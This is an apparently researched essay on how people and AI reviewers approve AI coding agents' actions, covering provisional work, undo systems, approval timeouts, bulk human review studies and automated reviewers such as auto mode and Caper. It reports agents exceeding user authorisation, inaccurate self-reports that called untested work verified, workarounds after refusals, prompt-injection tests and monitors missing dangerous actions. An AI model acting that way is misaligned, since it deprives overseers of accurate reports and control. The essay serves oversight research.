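The harness must distinguish "pending" from "done". In *How do I run a longrunning function tool within a Sequential/Loop Agent?*, a user of Google's Agent Development Kit describes two agents meant to run in sequence, the first of which needs an approval. When the approval tool returned "pending", the software went straight on to the second agent, which another user suspected was due to a missing setting. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) gives background jobs six possible states, including "unknown" for a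 job whose reply never came. The caller must then check what happened before resubmitting the job, so that a lost message doesn't cause two merges.

Yakushev and colleagues built a framework that lets a model take in new information while it is still thinking. They found that models could define and change their own parallel routines, but not yet reliably. For now, developers therefore have to decide in advance what an agent may do while it waits.

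While it waits, the agent is safest doing work that doesn't depend on the decision, such as converting the product catalogue. If the request is rejected, none of that work has to be redone. But if there are only 25 minutes of such work and the wait is an hour, the agent is still idle for 35 minutes. Some of the work may also be less independent than it looks. Order histories, for example, depend on the customer merge, because every order carries a customer number and the merge changes some of those numbers.

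### Provisional work and the pull request

Once the agent has finished the work that doesn't depend on the decision, it can continue provisionally in a place that nobody outside relies on yet. The work takes effect only after it is approved. The most common example is probably the pull request, which software teams used long before they had agents.

The agent creates a branch, a parallel version of the code, and edits and tests there. It then opens a pull request, which shows reviewers every changed line. They can comment, ask for changes, close the request or merge it into the main code. While it waits, the agent can open another branch and begin the next job. If the reviewers close the request, nobody has to undo anything, because the change was never in the main code.

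Vendors have started to have agents submit work for later review instead of stopping to ask questions. Claude Code's background agents used to stop and ask when they finished a piece of code, but now they open a draft pull request, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026). Cursor offers agents that each work on their own virtual machine and branch, which leaves the user's copy of the code unchanged. The overnight agent in Vorwerck also submitted its three pieces of work as pull requests. All three then needed review at once, which can overload reviewers.

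A branch isolates only files. If the agent tests its code by running a script that writes to the live database or sends email, those effects remain even if the pull request is rejected. In the migration, a pull request can hold the merge script but not the merged records, so the company needs a copy of the database for those. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* recommends an isolated workspace for each task and has a person take over if any output lands outside it.

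Copies also go out of date. While the agent works on a copied customer table, customers keep changing their addresses in the original, and replacing the original with the copy would erase those changes. The agent would do better to rerun the approved script on the current records. The person should approve the script along with a preview of its effects, and treat the copy as evidence that the script works.

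### GoEX and undoing afterwards

An agent can also act on the real system immediately and reverse the action if the person objects. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for this based on "post-facto validation", in which a person judges the result of an action instead of the proposal. They argue that results are often easier to judge than code, but concede that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

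GoEX has two safeguards, undo and damage confinement. Damage confinement limits what the agent can reach when undo isn't possible, for example by letting it read email but not send any.

For calls to outside services, GoEX keeps a table that pairs each action with its reverse. If an action has no entry, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new action, and developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves. Even "delete a Slack message" doesn't reliably reverse "send a Slack message", because the delete command may also need the number of messages to remove.

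For databases, GoEX offers two methods. With reversal, it makes the change immediately and has a model write a command to undo it. It can test both commands on a small imitation of the database, also written by a model. With versioning, it holds the change open in a database transaction until the person commits it or rolls it back. Versioning guarantees that the change can be undone, but it takes more computing, and other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. Holding the customer merge open for an hour could block the website from updating those customers' records. Reversal lets other users keep working, but the company depends on an undo command that a model wrote and tested on made-up data.

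GoEX uses Git for files and confines the agent to one directory because Git can't track changes outside it. For outside services, it limits damage more crudely, by searching the user's request for a service's name and handing over only the matching credentials. The paper presents a design and doesn't measure how often the generated undo commands work.

Patil and colleagues also suggested that services offer dry runs, which show what an action would change without changing it. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, build such previews into a business system with 85 tools. Each tool is labeled as read-only, as writing within the caller's own area, or as committing, which means that its effects are irreversible or spread beyond that area. Tools that commit must always show a preview.

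Their system uses reversibility mainly to decide when to ask. Risk rises by one level if an action can't be undone, by another if it affects more than ten records, and by another if it handles more than five items in a batch. Merging several thousand customer records would raise the risk from "low" to "critical" without a backup, but only to "high" with one. A company could therefore use the same scale to decide which actions an agent may take before approval and reverse later.

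### When continuing pays

Suppose a person will approve a request with probability p and take L minutes to answer. If they reject it, the agent needs u minutes to undo what it did in the meantime. Let h be the expected harm that nobody can undo, expressed in minutes. Compared with waiting, continuing pays when:

pL > (1 − p)u + h

The left side is the expected saving. If the decision is an approval, the agent has gained L minutes of useful work. The right side includes only cleanup time, because work discarded after a rejection was done while the agent would otherwise have been waiting. OpenAI's documentation describes a similar trade-off for automatic checks. It recommends letting the agent start while the check runs if speed matters more than avoiding speculative work, and making it wait if starting is too costly or risky.

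Suppose the agent tries the merge on a copy and builds on it while the request is open. The chance of approval is p = 0.9, the wait is L = 60 minutes, and undoing the work takes u = 30 minutes. The expected saving is 54 minutes and the expected time spent undoing work is 3 minutes, for a net saving of 51 minutes. With these times, and no irreversible harm, continuing saves time on average whenever the chance of approval is above one in three.

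Now suppose that during the hour the agent also emails 5,000 customers to tell them their accounts have been merged. If the person rejects the merge, the emails can't be unsent. If 2 percent of the recipients contact the company and each conversation takes 6 minutes of staff time, the harm is 600 minutes. It has a 10 percent chance of happening, so h is 60.

| Case | Expected saving | Expected undo time | Expected lasting harm | Better choice |
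|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge on a copy, answer in 60 minutes | 54 | 3 | 0 | Continue, by 51 minutes |
| Merge on a copy, answer in 3 minutes | 2.7 | 3 | 0 | Wait, by 0.3 minutes |
| 60-minute wait, emails sent | 54 | 3 | 60 | Wait, by 9 minutes |
| 60-minute wait, emails written but held | 54 | 3 | 0 | Continue, by 51 minutes |

The company would break even if the emails caused 510 minutes of harm, or about 6 seconds per customer, and an email that revealed one spouse's orders to the other could do far more damage than that. Holding the emails as drafts avoids the problem and keeps almost all of the saving. It is better to decide separately for each action whether the agent should go ahead than to decide once for the whole task.

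A longer wait doesn't necessarily weaken the case for continuing, even though the agent has more to undo if approval is denied. If undo time is proportional to working time, the time saved by an approval and the time spent undoing work after a denial both grow in proportion to the wait, so its length doesn't affect the comparison. With a 90 percent chance of approval and no lasting harm, continuing saves time on average as long as undoing the work takes less than nine times as long as doing it.

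In the formula, p is the chance that the reviewer approves the action, not the chance that the action is right. If the reviewer wrongly approves the faulty merge, the damage happens whether or not the agent waited. The company should also estimate p for the specific kind of request, since Anthropic's 97 percent approval rate for all permission prompts may be too high for a request to merge customer records.

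### When nobody answers

The calculation assumes that an answer comes eventually. Often it doesn't, and the software has to treat silence as something.

Some products treat a user's silence as consent. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says that if users of Jules, Google's coding agent, navigate away from a plan, a timer will eventually approve it. Devin similarly goes ahead after thirty seconds. Google later added an AI critic for auto-approved plans, and *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports 9.5 percent fewer failed tasks as a result. Even if the critic improves a plan, the user still hasn't agreed to it.

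Claude Code briefly did something similar with questions. According to nocode.tech, version 2.1.198 waited 60 seconds for an answer and then told the agent to use its best judgement, showing a countdown only for the last 20 seconds. If someone had answered part of a question and stepped away, the software submitted the incomplete answer. The timer applied to questions about the work, not to permission prompts. But "what counts as a duplicate customer?" is a question about the work, and the agent's best judgement was to match email addresses. Anthropic turned the timer off by default within days. Users can still switch it on, since without it the agent does nothing until they come back, as Tsukuboshi (2026) explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*.

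Whether it is safer to treat silence as refusal depends on what the agent asked for. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a Cursor user had explicitly asked the agent to plan before working, then switched to another task. The agent's request to enter plan mode expired after 15 seconds, and the software told the agent that the user had rejected it, which removed the safeguard the user had requested. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, another user found that Cursor's questions timed out even when an answer was half typed or already selected. In the migration, an automatic refusal would prevent the old database from being deleted, but it could also block an urgent request to point the website back to that database.

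If a reviewer doesn't reply, it is usually better to record "no answer", hold that action, and let the agent continue with whatever it safely can. Someone still has to follow up, because a request without a time limit can stall the task forever. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after 4 hours, escalates to a manager after 24, and gives up after 7 days. AWS suggests asking a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back on a safe default, which typically means blocking the action. It also recommends storing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the action's likely consequences with the request, which should help a second reviewer who is new to the task.

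### Approvals that no longer fit

A late approval can be as troublesome as none if the agent's other work has changed what the approved action would do. Suppose the agent asks at noon to merge 3,000 pairs of records, and the person approves at five. By then the agent has imported customers from another table, and the same script would merge 3,400 pairs, including 400 the person never saw.

LangChain advises developers to re-read prices, stock levels or policies after a long pause and before acting on them. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for software that authorises agents' actions, the software treats a human approval as one fact about the current situation and evaluates the action afresh, so it can still block something that a person approved hours ago. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* likewise ties an approval to one action in one context and rules out using it as indefinite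 permission. For the merge, the harness could recount the affected pairs and ask the person again if the number had changed by more than, say, 1 percent.

The action itself can also change while the request is open. Pan and Hou's system saves a snapshot of the arguments when it sends the request, and Cloudflare's system records the method and arguments awaiting approval. LangChain says a changed request needs a new job, and that developers shouldn't rewrite the old one when the agent resumes.

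An agent that keeps working makes this harder, because it can edit files that the request names but doesn't contain. If the person approved "run merge.py" and the agent has since improved merge.py, the action is different even though the arguments are identical. The saved request therefore needs a copy or a digital fingerprint of the script, and the harness should refuse to run any version that doesn't match.

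### Stacked work and effects that remain

Patil and colleagues warn that a system can build further work on a mistake when feedback comes late. If the agent has four requests open, each for work that builds on the one before, and each has a 90 percent chance of approval, the chance that all four are approved is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. With seven requests, it falls to 48 percent. Rejecting the merge would also invalidate the order histories that the agent attached to the merged customers, and any totals computed from them.

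To undo such a stack safely, the harness has to track which work depends on which request and reverse the latest work first. A company can keep this manageable by limiting how many open requests may build on one another and by asking reviewers to answer the oldest request first, since the others depend on it. Undoing work is much harder once other people have edited the results. If a colleague has corrected a merged record by hand, restoring the old version erases the correction.

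Other actions can't be fully undone even though the software has an undo button. Deleting a Slack message removes the text, but a colleague may have already read it and acted on it. If the agent pushes a branch that contains a password, deleting the branch doesn't remove the copies others have downloaded, so the company has to change the password. Two of the engineers in Vorwerck let an AI reviewer approve most of their agents' work but make exceptions for some messages to other people. One checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and the other doesn't allow automatic approval of Slack messages or emails.

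Some of the migration's forty risky steps change who can read the live customer records. The agent should wait for approval before taking these steps, because their commit point is the moment the access opens. If the agent opens the records to the wrong group and a person objects an hour later, it can restore the old permissions in seconds, but anyone in that group may already have downloaded the customer list. The risk is easier to overlook because u is close to zero by the formula, which makes continuing look almost harmless.

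## Can people still judge the work when they review it late and in bulk?

Someone who reviews the customer merge at a checkpoint, or answers the agent's request five hours after it arrived, did not watch the agent work. They have to reconstruct what it did from a log, a summary or the finished result before deciding whether it was right. Batched checkpoints and asynchronous sign-off assume that people can do this. In the experiments that come closest to testing that assumption, people missed roughly half of the errors that had not been flagged for them.

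### Reading the record afterwards

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one, people ran the pizza, recipe and aquarium errands described earlier, all at the same time, and could check the agent's log of steps, summaries and screenshots. The person and the agent together got the recipe list wrong in 5 of 10 attempts and the aquarium savings wrong in 10 of 12. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated one. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

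Participants found the log long and repetitive. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back", which is what a late reviewer has to do. Reading carefully didn't always help, because the log could be wrong. In one pizza order, the participant believed the log when it listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a written answer that linked to the evidence, and 65 percent with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart probably encourages this, because it shows a sensible sequence of steps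 and hides a mistake inside one of them. A list of steps such as "copy the tables, merge duplicates, run tests" could hide a mistake in the same way.

For the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and highlighted the relevant evidence. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The table gives the effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

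| Measure | Ordinary log | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds taken, when the person found the error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when the person missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the interval includes zero, so there may have been no real saving. Accuracy rose from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The published averages imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. People were also more confident about the 11 errors they missed when they used the new display.

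The green ticks on the checklist may partly explain this result. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Participants could also use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which few reviewers could do for a four-hour migration. This may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

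### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks. Two tasks had correct code, two had a silent defect that the supplied tests didn't catch, and two had failing tests and a comment explaining the problem. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

People readily dealt with the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39 percent). The rate varied from 1 in 12 on the hardest task to 9 in 12 on the easiest. In the hardest task, the program was supposed to combine overlapping class bookings but also combined classes that ran back to back. This resembles the mistake in the migration, where the agent combines customers who only look like duplicates.

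In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests. In 23 of those, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases, participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed the defect in two other cases without a targeted check.

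Most of the loss came from not knowing what to check. One program that added up customers' bills ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge misses this defect, but a test with a charge and an equal refund reveals it, because the total should be zero. Similarly, someone could test the merge on two records for one customer and conclude that it works, because the fault appears only when two customers share an email address.

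In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect survived, the reviewer rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company can't rely on reviewers to say which of their approvals need a second look. Reviewers spent longer on the tasks where they recognised the defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8), though some of that time presumably went on fixing it. Programming skill seemed to help, but the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

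Seeing a failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, it is a problem for batched review, because someone reviewing a long batch of mostly good work will usually reach a rare defect after several correct items.

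A real late review would be harder in most respects. These participants were present while the agent worked and had one short function to judge, and a third of their tasks contained a silent defect. But nothing depended on the result, and at least one participant admitted to checking less for that reason.

### A queue that never empties

Reviewers also have to keep up. Suppose an engineer spends two hours a day reviewing agents' work and needs 12 minutes for each piece, enough time for ten pieces. If the agents submit twelve a day, the backlog grows by two pieces a day and reaches 100 after fifty working days. A piece submitted at that point waits ten working days for its turn.

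Long waits start before the agents reach the review capacity of ten pieces a day, because work arrives in bursts. In the simplest textbook model, where arrivals and review times are both random, a piece takes an average of 1/(capacity − arrivals) days from arrival to the end of its review. That is half a day when eight pieces arrive per day, one day when nine do, and ten days when 9.9 do.

The engineer can't slow the agents down or hire more reviewers, but they can stop the queue growing by spending 10 minutes on each piece instead of 12. If submissions double to 24 a day, they have to cut that to 5 minutes. Skimming shortens the queue the same afternoon, but the defects the engineer misses may take months to appear, perhaps in somebody else's work.

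He and colleagues observed something like this at the software company mentioned earlier. Their data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 to 44 pull requests a month.

People reviewed a smaller share of this work and commented less often when they did. The share of pull requests that reviewers commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. As the work arriving for each reviewer doubled, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved silently. By the figures given earlier, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Comments are only a rough measure of a review's depth, since a reviewer may read carefully and approve without comment.

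Review also took longer. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to final decision than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a commented review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, the same threshold peaked at 66 hours and then fell, but only because more of them bypassed detailed review.

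Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes. They were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written pull request, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than busy with repairs.

Neither measure captures defects that nobody has noticed yet. For example, if the agent merged a couple's customer records, the couple might not complain for months. He and colleagues had no incident records and couldn't match later fixes to the code they repaired. They also studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on it.

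### What reviewers could check instead

Reviewers may be able to handle more work if they get better evidence and don't have to read everything. Tests are the easiest evidence to get in bulk because a computer can run them, but they catch only what somebody thought to test. To build a benchmark, Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to the behavior of various programs, all of which passed the programs' existing tests. For example, a change might score answers by similarity of meaning where the documentation requires an exact match.

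An agent that writes both the merge script and its tests will probably assume in both that one email address means one person. It would be safer for the reviewer to write a few tests before seeing the agent's work. One test could check that two people with the same address remain two customers, but the reviewer would still have to think of that case.

Sampling asks less of the reviewer's imagination. If a share f of the items is bad and the reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad item is:

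1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, if 5 percent of items are bad, a reviewer needs to check 14 to have an even chance of finding one, 45 for a 90 percent chance and 90 for a 99 percent chance. Suppose 5 percent of the 3,000 merged pairs in the migration are couples. The reviewer could look through 45 random pairs in a few minutes and would have a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one couple.

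Reviewers would also have to recognise a bad item when they saw it. If they did so only 39 percent of the time, as with the silent defects, they would need to check about 117 pairs instead of 45. Two different first names side by side should be easier to notice than a bug in a program, so the true number is probably closer to 45.

Sampling works here because one faulty rule affects many records, but it is likely to miss a mistake that happens once. If a single step gives the wrong group access to customer records, a random sample of 45 of the 600 steps has a 7.5 percent chance of including it. The company should sample the results of bulk operations and check each risky one-off step.

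The audits proposed in that paper use sampling to check people's understanding. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks those who accepted it to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, any release that depends on it has to wait. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In the migration, an auditor could ask whoever signed off the merge what counts as a duplicate customer. If they don't know, their approval did little to check the work.

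### Reports written by the agent under review

A summary is usually the quickest thing to read, and reviewers already use AI to understand changes. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of the developers surveyed had used it to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25 percent had used it to decide which changes deserved attention. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the problem of volume.

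An agent that summarizes its own work repeats its misunderstandings in the summary. If it assumes that each email address belongs to one person, it will report that it removed 3,000 duplicates. The number is accurate and the agent isn't hiding anything, but the reviewer won't learn that some of those records belonged to couples who share an address.

To improve such reports, Sun and colleagues tried having Codex review its own work. Software that uses no AI model first sorts code and logs into groups of related evidence, each linked to its source. Before carrying out a plan, the agent looks for important choices that the user left open. Before reporting, it looks for changes it made to the planned method and checks whether the evidence supports its conclusions. It has to inspect the evidence before it records a finding.

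The researchers ran each of their five research tasks once with the system and once without. In one task, Codex without the system reported that extra training data had improved a classifier by 3.33 percentage points. With the system, Codex traced the extra data and found that 8 of the 80 added samples were altered copies of the data used to measure the improvement. It told the user and kept the original version. In another task, a check of an external service had passed by reusing a saved response. Without the system, Codex reported the service as verified, but with it, Codex said the live connection was still untested. In a third, Codex had to choose between a setting with better accuracy and one with better recall. It chose accuracy and explained the assumption afterwards when working without the system, but asked the user first when working with it.

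The reports were better in all five cases, but five single comparisons can't establish a success rate. The researchers also adapted the tasks from known failures of the kinds the reviews look for.

The benefit was smaller in their larger test, which used 100 real coding sessions where a user later objected to something the agent had done. Eight AI models each read the log up to that point and tried to identify the decision the user should have checked. With the raw log, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of sessions, depending on the model. Every model did better with the organised evidence, and the range rose to 37 to 61 percent.

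False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In a separate test with the organised evidence, half of the sessions contained a decision that the user should have seen. GLM-5.3 flagged 54 percent of those sessions and 16 percent of the others. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94 percent and 84 percent, which is nearly everything. If only one in ten real sessions contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would flag about 20 sessions in every 100, and about five of those 20 would contain one. The reviewer would read a fifth of the sessions and find just over half of the ones that needed the user's attention. That may be acceptable for routine changes, but not for deleting a customer database.

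More evidence might not have helped much. Sun and colleagues examined three models' failures on the 100 sessions, and in every case the model already had the relevant evidence but misjudged it. Some of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* also misjudged their own test results.

Sun and colleagues scored their system with fixed rules and other AI models, and didn't test whether people catch more mistakes when they read its reports. They may not, since the linked checklist made people more confident without helping them find more errors. The agent under review also writes the assessment. For the merge, the company could have the harness attach the customer counts, the exact matching rule and 45 random pairs of merged records to the agent's report, so that the reviewer can check evidence the agent didn't select.

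## Can an AI reviewer cover the gaps between human approvals?

If the company approves the migration plan and then reviews the work every 40 steps, no person checks the steps in between, and a single one could expose or destroy customer records. Those steps can run unchecked, as in Claude Code's bypass mode, or an automated check can cover them.

Several vendors of coding agents now use a second AI model as a reviewer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, which uses such a reviewer, would become the default in most of its Claude apps. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar reviewer that Cursor turns on by default for new users.

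### From the sandbox to the reviewer

In OpenAI's Codex, most actions need no review because they happen inside the sandbox, which by default has no network access and lets the agent edit only certain folders. If the migration agent tries to run a command on the live customer database, which is outside the sandbox, the command needs review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex sends such requests to a second agent whose only job is to decide whether the action should run. This AI reviewer gets the exact request and a shortened record of the conversation, and returns a decision with a reason.

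If the AI reviewer approves, the work continues. If it refuses, the first agent receives the reason and instructions to find a materially safer route or ask the user, and not to use a workaround to reach the same result. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Trębacz and colleagues keep acting and reviewing separate because an agent trained to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle.

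Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, and sends most other actions to its AI reviewer. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also hides tool results, where an attacker might have planted instructions. But the reviewer then can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or made it up. OpenAI gives its reviewer tool results, and Cursor's reviewer can open the file that a command would run.

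After the AI reviewer refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which only works if the user is there. In March 2026, Anthropic said that an unattended run would end at this point. By November, according to its documentation, the refused action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so an overnight migration could have dozens of actions refused before anyone finds out.

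### Three stops in 10,000 actions

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions from April 2026, the AI reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests it received. The agent found a safer route after 4 of the refusals and stopped for the user after the other 3. OpenAI says agents with the reviewer stop for a person roughly 1/200 as often as agents under manual approval. At the snapshot's rate, the 600-step migration would stop for a person in about one run out of six, though a migration is riskier than average work.

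An AI reviewer also removes most of the waiting. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one that took a median of about three seconds per decision. Forty such decisions would take about two minutes, compared with the 260 minutes that forty human approvals added in the earlier example.

Rarely stopping the agent is a benefit only if the AI reviewer refuses the right actions. Dangerous requests are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on synthetic cases. It refused 90.3 percent of the overeager actions, in which an agent, without the user intending it, transfers data, weakens security or does something irreversible. If that rate held in the snapshot and all seven refusals were right, about one of the 713 actions the reviewer approved would have been dangerous.

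Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. It missed 17 percent of them, or about nine. Auto mode's reviewer first applies a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then checks more slowly whatever the filter blocks. By itself, the filter missed only 6.6 percent of the dangerous actions, but it also blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. The second stage cut those false alarms to 0.4 percent but more than doubled the misses. In a migration with forty harmless requests, the filter alone would raise three or four false alarms, while the full system would raise about one every six migrations. A machine reviewer therefore also trades some safety for fewer interruptions.

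Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode. On synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, the share it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

### Safer sessions and more code

Anthropic's main evidence from real use is a comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4 percent of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. The gap held at every severity level the company tested.

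People's choice of mode may skew these figures. The flagging may skew them too, because the figures are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer runs contain more to flag. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead of the lower one. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so the figures can't show which mode is safer per session.

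Anthropic also reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25 percent more pull requests. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the most productive users may have switched it on first. If the increase is real, somebody has to review the extra work. The engineer in the earlier example could review ten pieces a day. When eight arrived each day, each took half a day on average to clear, including the wait. With 25 percent more work, ten would arrive each day and the average wait would keep growing.

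OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to agents, so they benefit when agents run longer without stopping. Anthropic also paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare its agents with OpenAI's. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in what the agents read. None of its 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex reviewer.

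The same test shows that most of this difference came from the models. Without a reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time against Claude models and 19.03 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewer for Claude therefore had almost nothing to stop, while OpenAI's reviewer cut successful attacks by about 70 percent. The test excluded both companies' browser safeguards, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards.

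### What outside researchers found

Independent results are less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear target, extent of possible damage or level of risk. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because more than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which it doesn't review. But it also missed 70 percent of the unauthorised actions it did review, and blocked 32 percent of the acceptable ones.

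Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. They tested the spring 2026 version. Still, "remove duplicate customers" is the sort of request they used, with a clear goal but an unclear scope.

A reviewer that reads only the text of a command also can't see what the command will do, because that depends on the files it runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues addressed this with Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sandbox and records what changed. An AI reviewer then judges a short report of the effects, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

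They used two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which carelessly carrying out a normal request does damage. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for also destroys a protected file. Each of these 102 tasks has a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Approval | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
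| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

The auto mode row isn't a fair measure of Anthropic's product, because the agent and the model behind the reviewer came from other companies. The comparison between the last two rows is more reliable, because only the approval method changed. When the researchers had a model predict a command's effects instead of observing them, harm also fell sharply, but the reviewer blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins.

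In one of their cases, a database migration, Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes with no backup. The reviewer blocked the command, and the agent made a backup and ran a safe version. However, Caper can restore only what stays inside its sandbox. The company in the example would have to give it a copy of the customer database, and even then the report on the merge would show 3,000 records disappearing, as planned.

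A reviewer who judges one action at a time, whether a person or a model, can miss a violation that spans several actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a 2026 paper on approval design, describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report and later emails the report. Each step passes its own check, but the auditor receives the raw rows. The paper proposes checking the combined effect of the work so far against the user's original instruction.

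Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that their reviewer doesn't guarantee security or protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. Protecting against scheming would take other kinds of monitoring. Willison responded to Anthropic's announcement by planning to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would leave less for any reviewer to catch.

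### Can a model know what the user wanted?

Wang and colleagues accept that a model can help check an agent. But they argue that it can't make the final decision, because it has to compare each action with the user's intent, which only the user can supply.

Some of Wang and colleagues' reasons are weaker now. In April 2026 they found that none of 21 systems relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, and they took this as evidence that people were indispensable. Claude Code and Cursor, two of the 21, have since made such a reviewer the default. Wang and colleagues also say that a person's direct statement is more reliable than a model's guess. That is true of a rule such as "read only the files in this folder", which software can enforce exactly. The claim is much weaker for a click on a permission prompt, since Anthropic's paid testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous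 commands they saw.

Critics also object that using one model to guard another is circular, because whatever misleads the agent may mislead its reviewer too. Anthropic partly addresses this by hiding tool results from the reviewer.

Their argument from missing information is harder to answer. Whether a couple who share an email address count as one customer depends on how the company does business. If nobody has written that down, even a more capable reviewer can't find it in the request. Anthropic's own analysis fits this view. In most of the missed actions it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that something the user said gave permission.

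But many dangerous actions can be recognised without private knowledge. Publishing the customer list would be wrong on any sensible reading of the migration request, and a model can refuse it as well as a person can. People may also fail to use the private knowledge they have. Somebody at the company who knows that couples share addresses may still approve a request to merge duplicates without thinking of couples.

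When the information is missing, the agent should ask for it. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep going without stopping for clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them, so the agent is less likely to ask what counts as a duplicate.

Wang and colleagues would rather have models look for such ambiguities before the work begins, while the person is still thinking about the task. They would also have models draft policies for people to edit, and they cite a system that predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy. That figure means little unless we know how often those users approved, since always predicting "approve" in Claude Code would be right 97 percent of the time.

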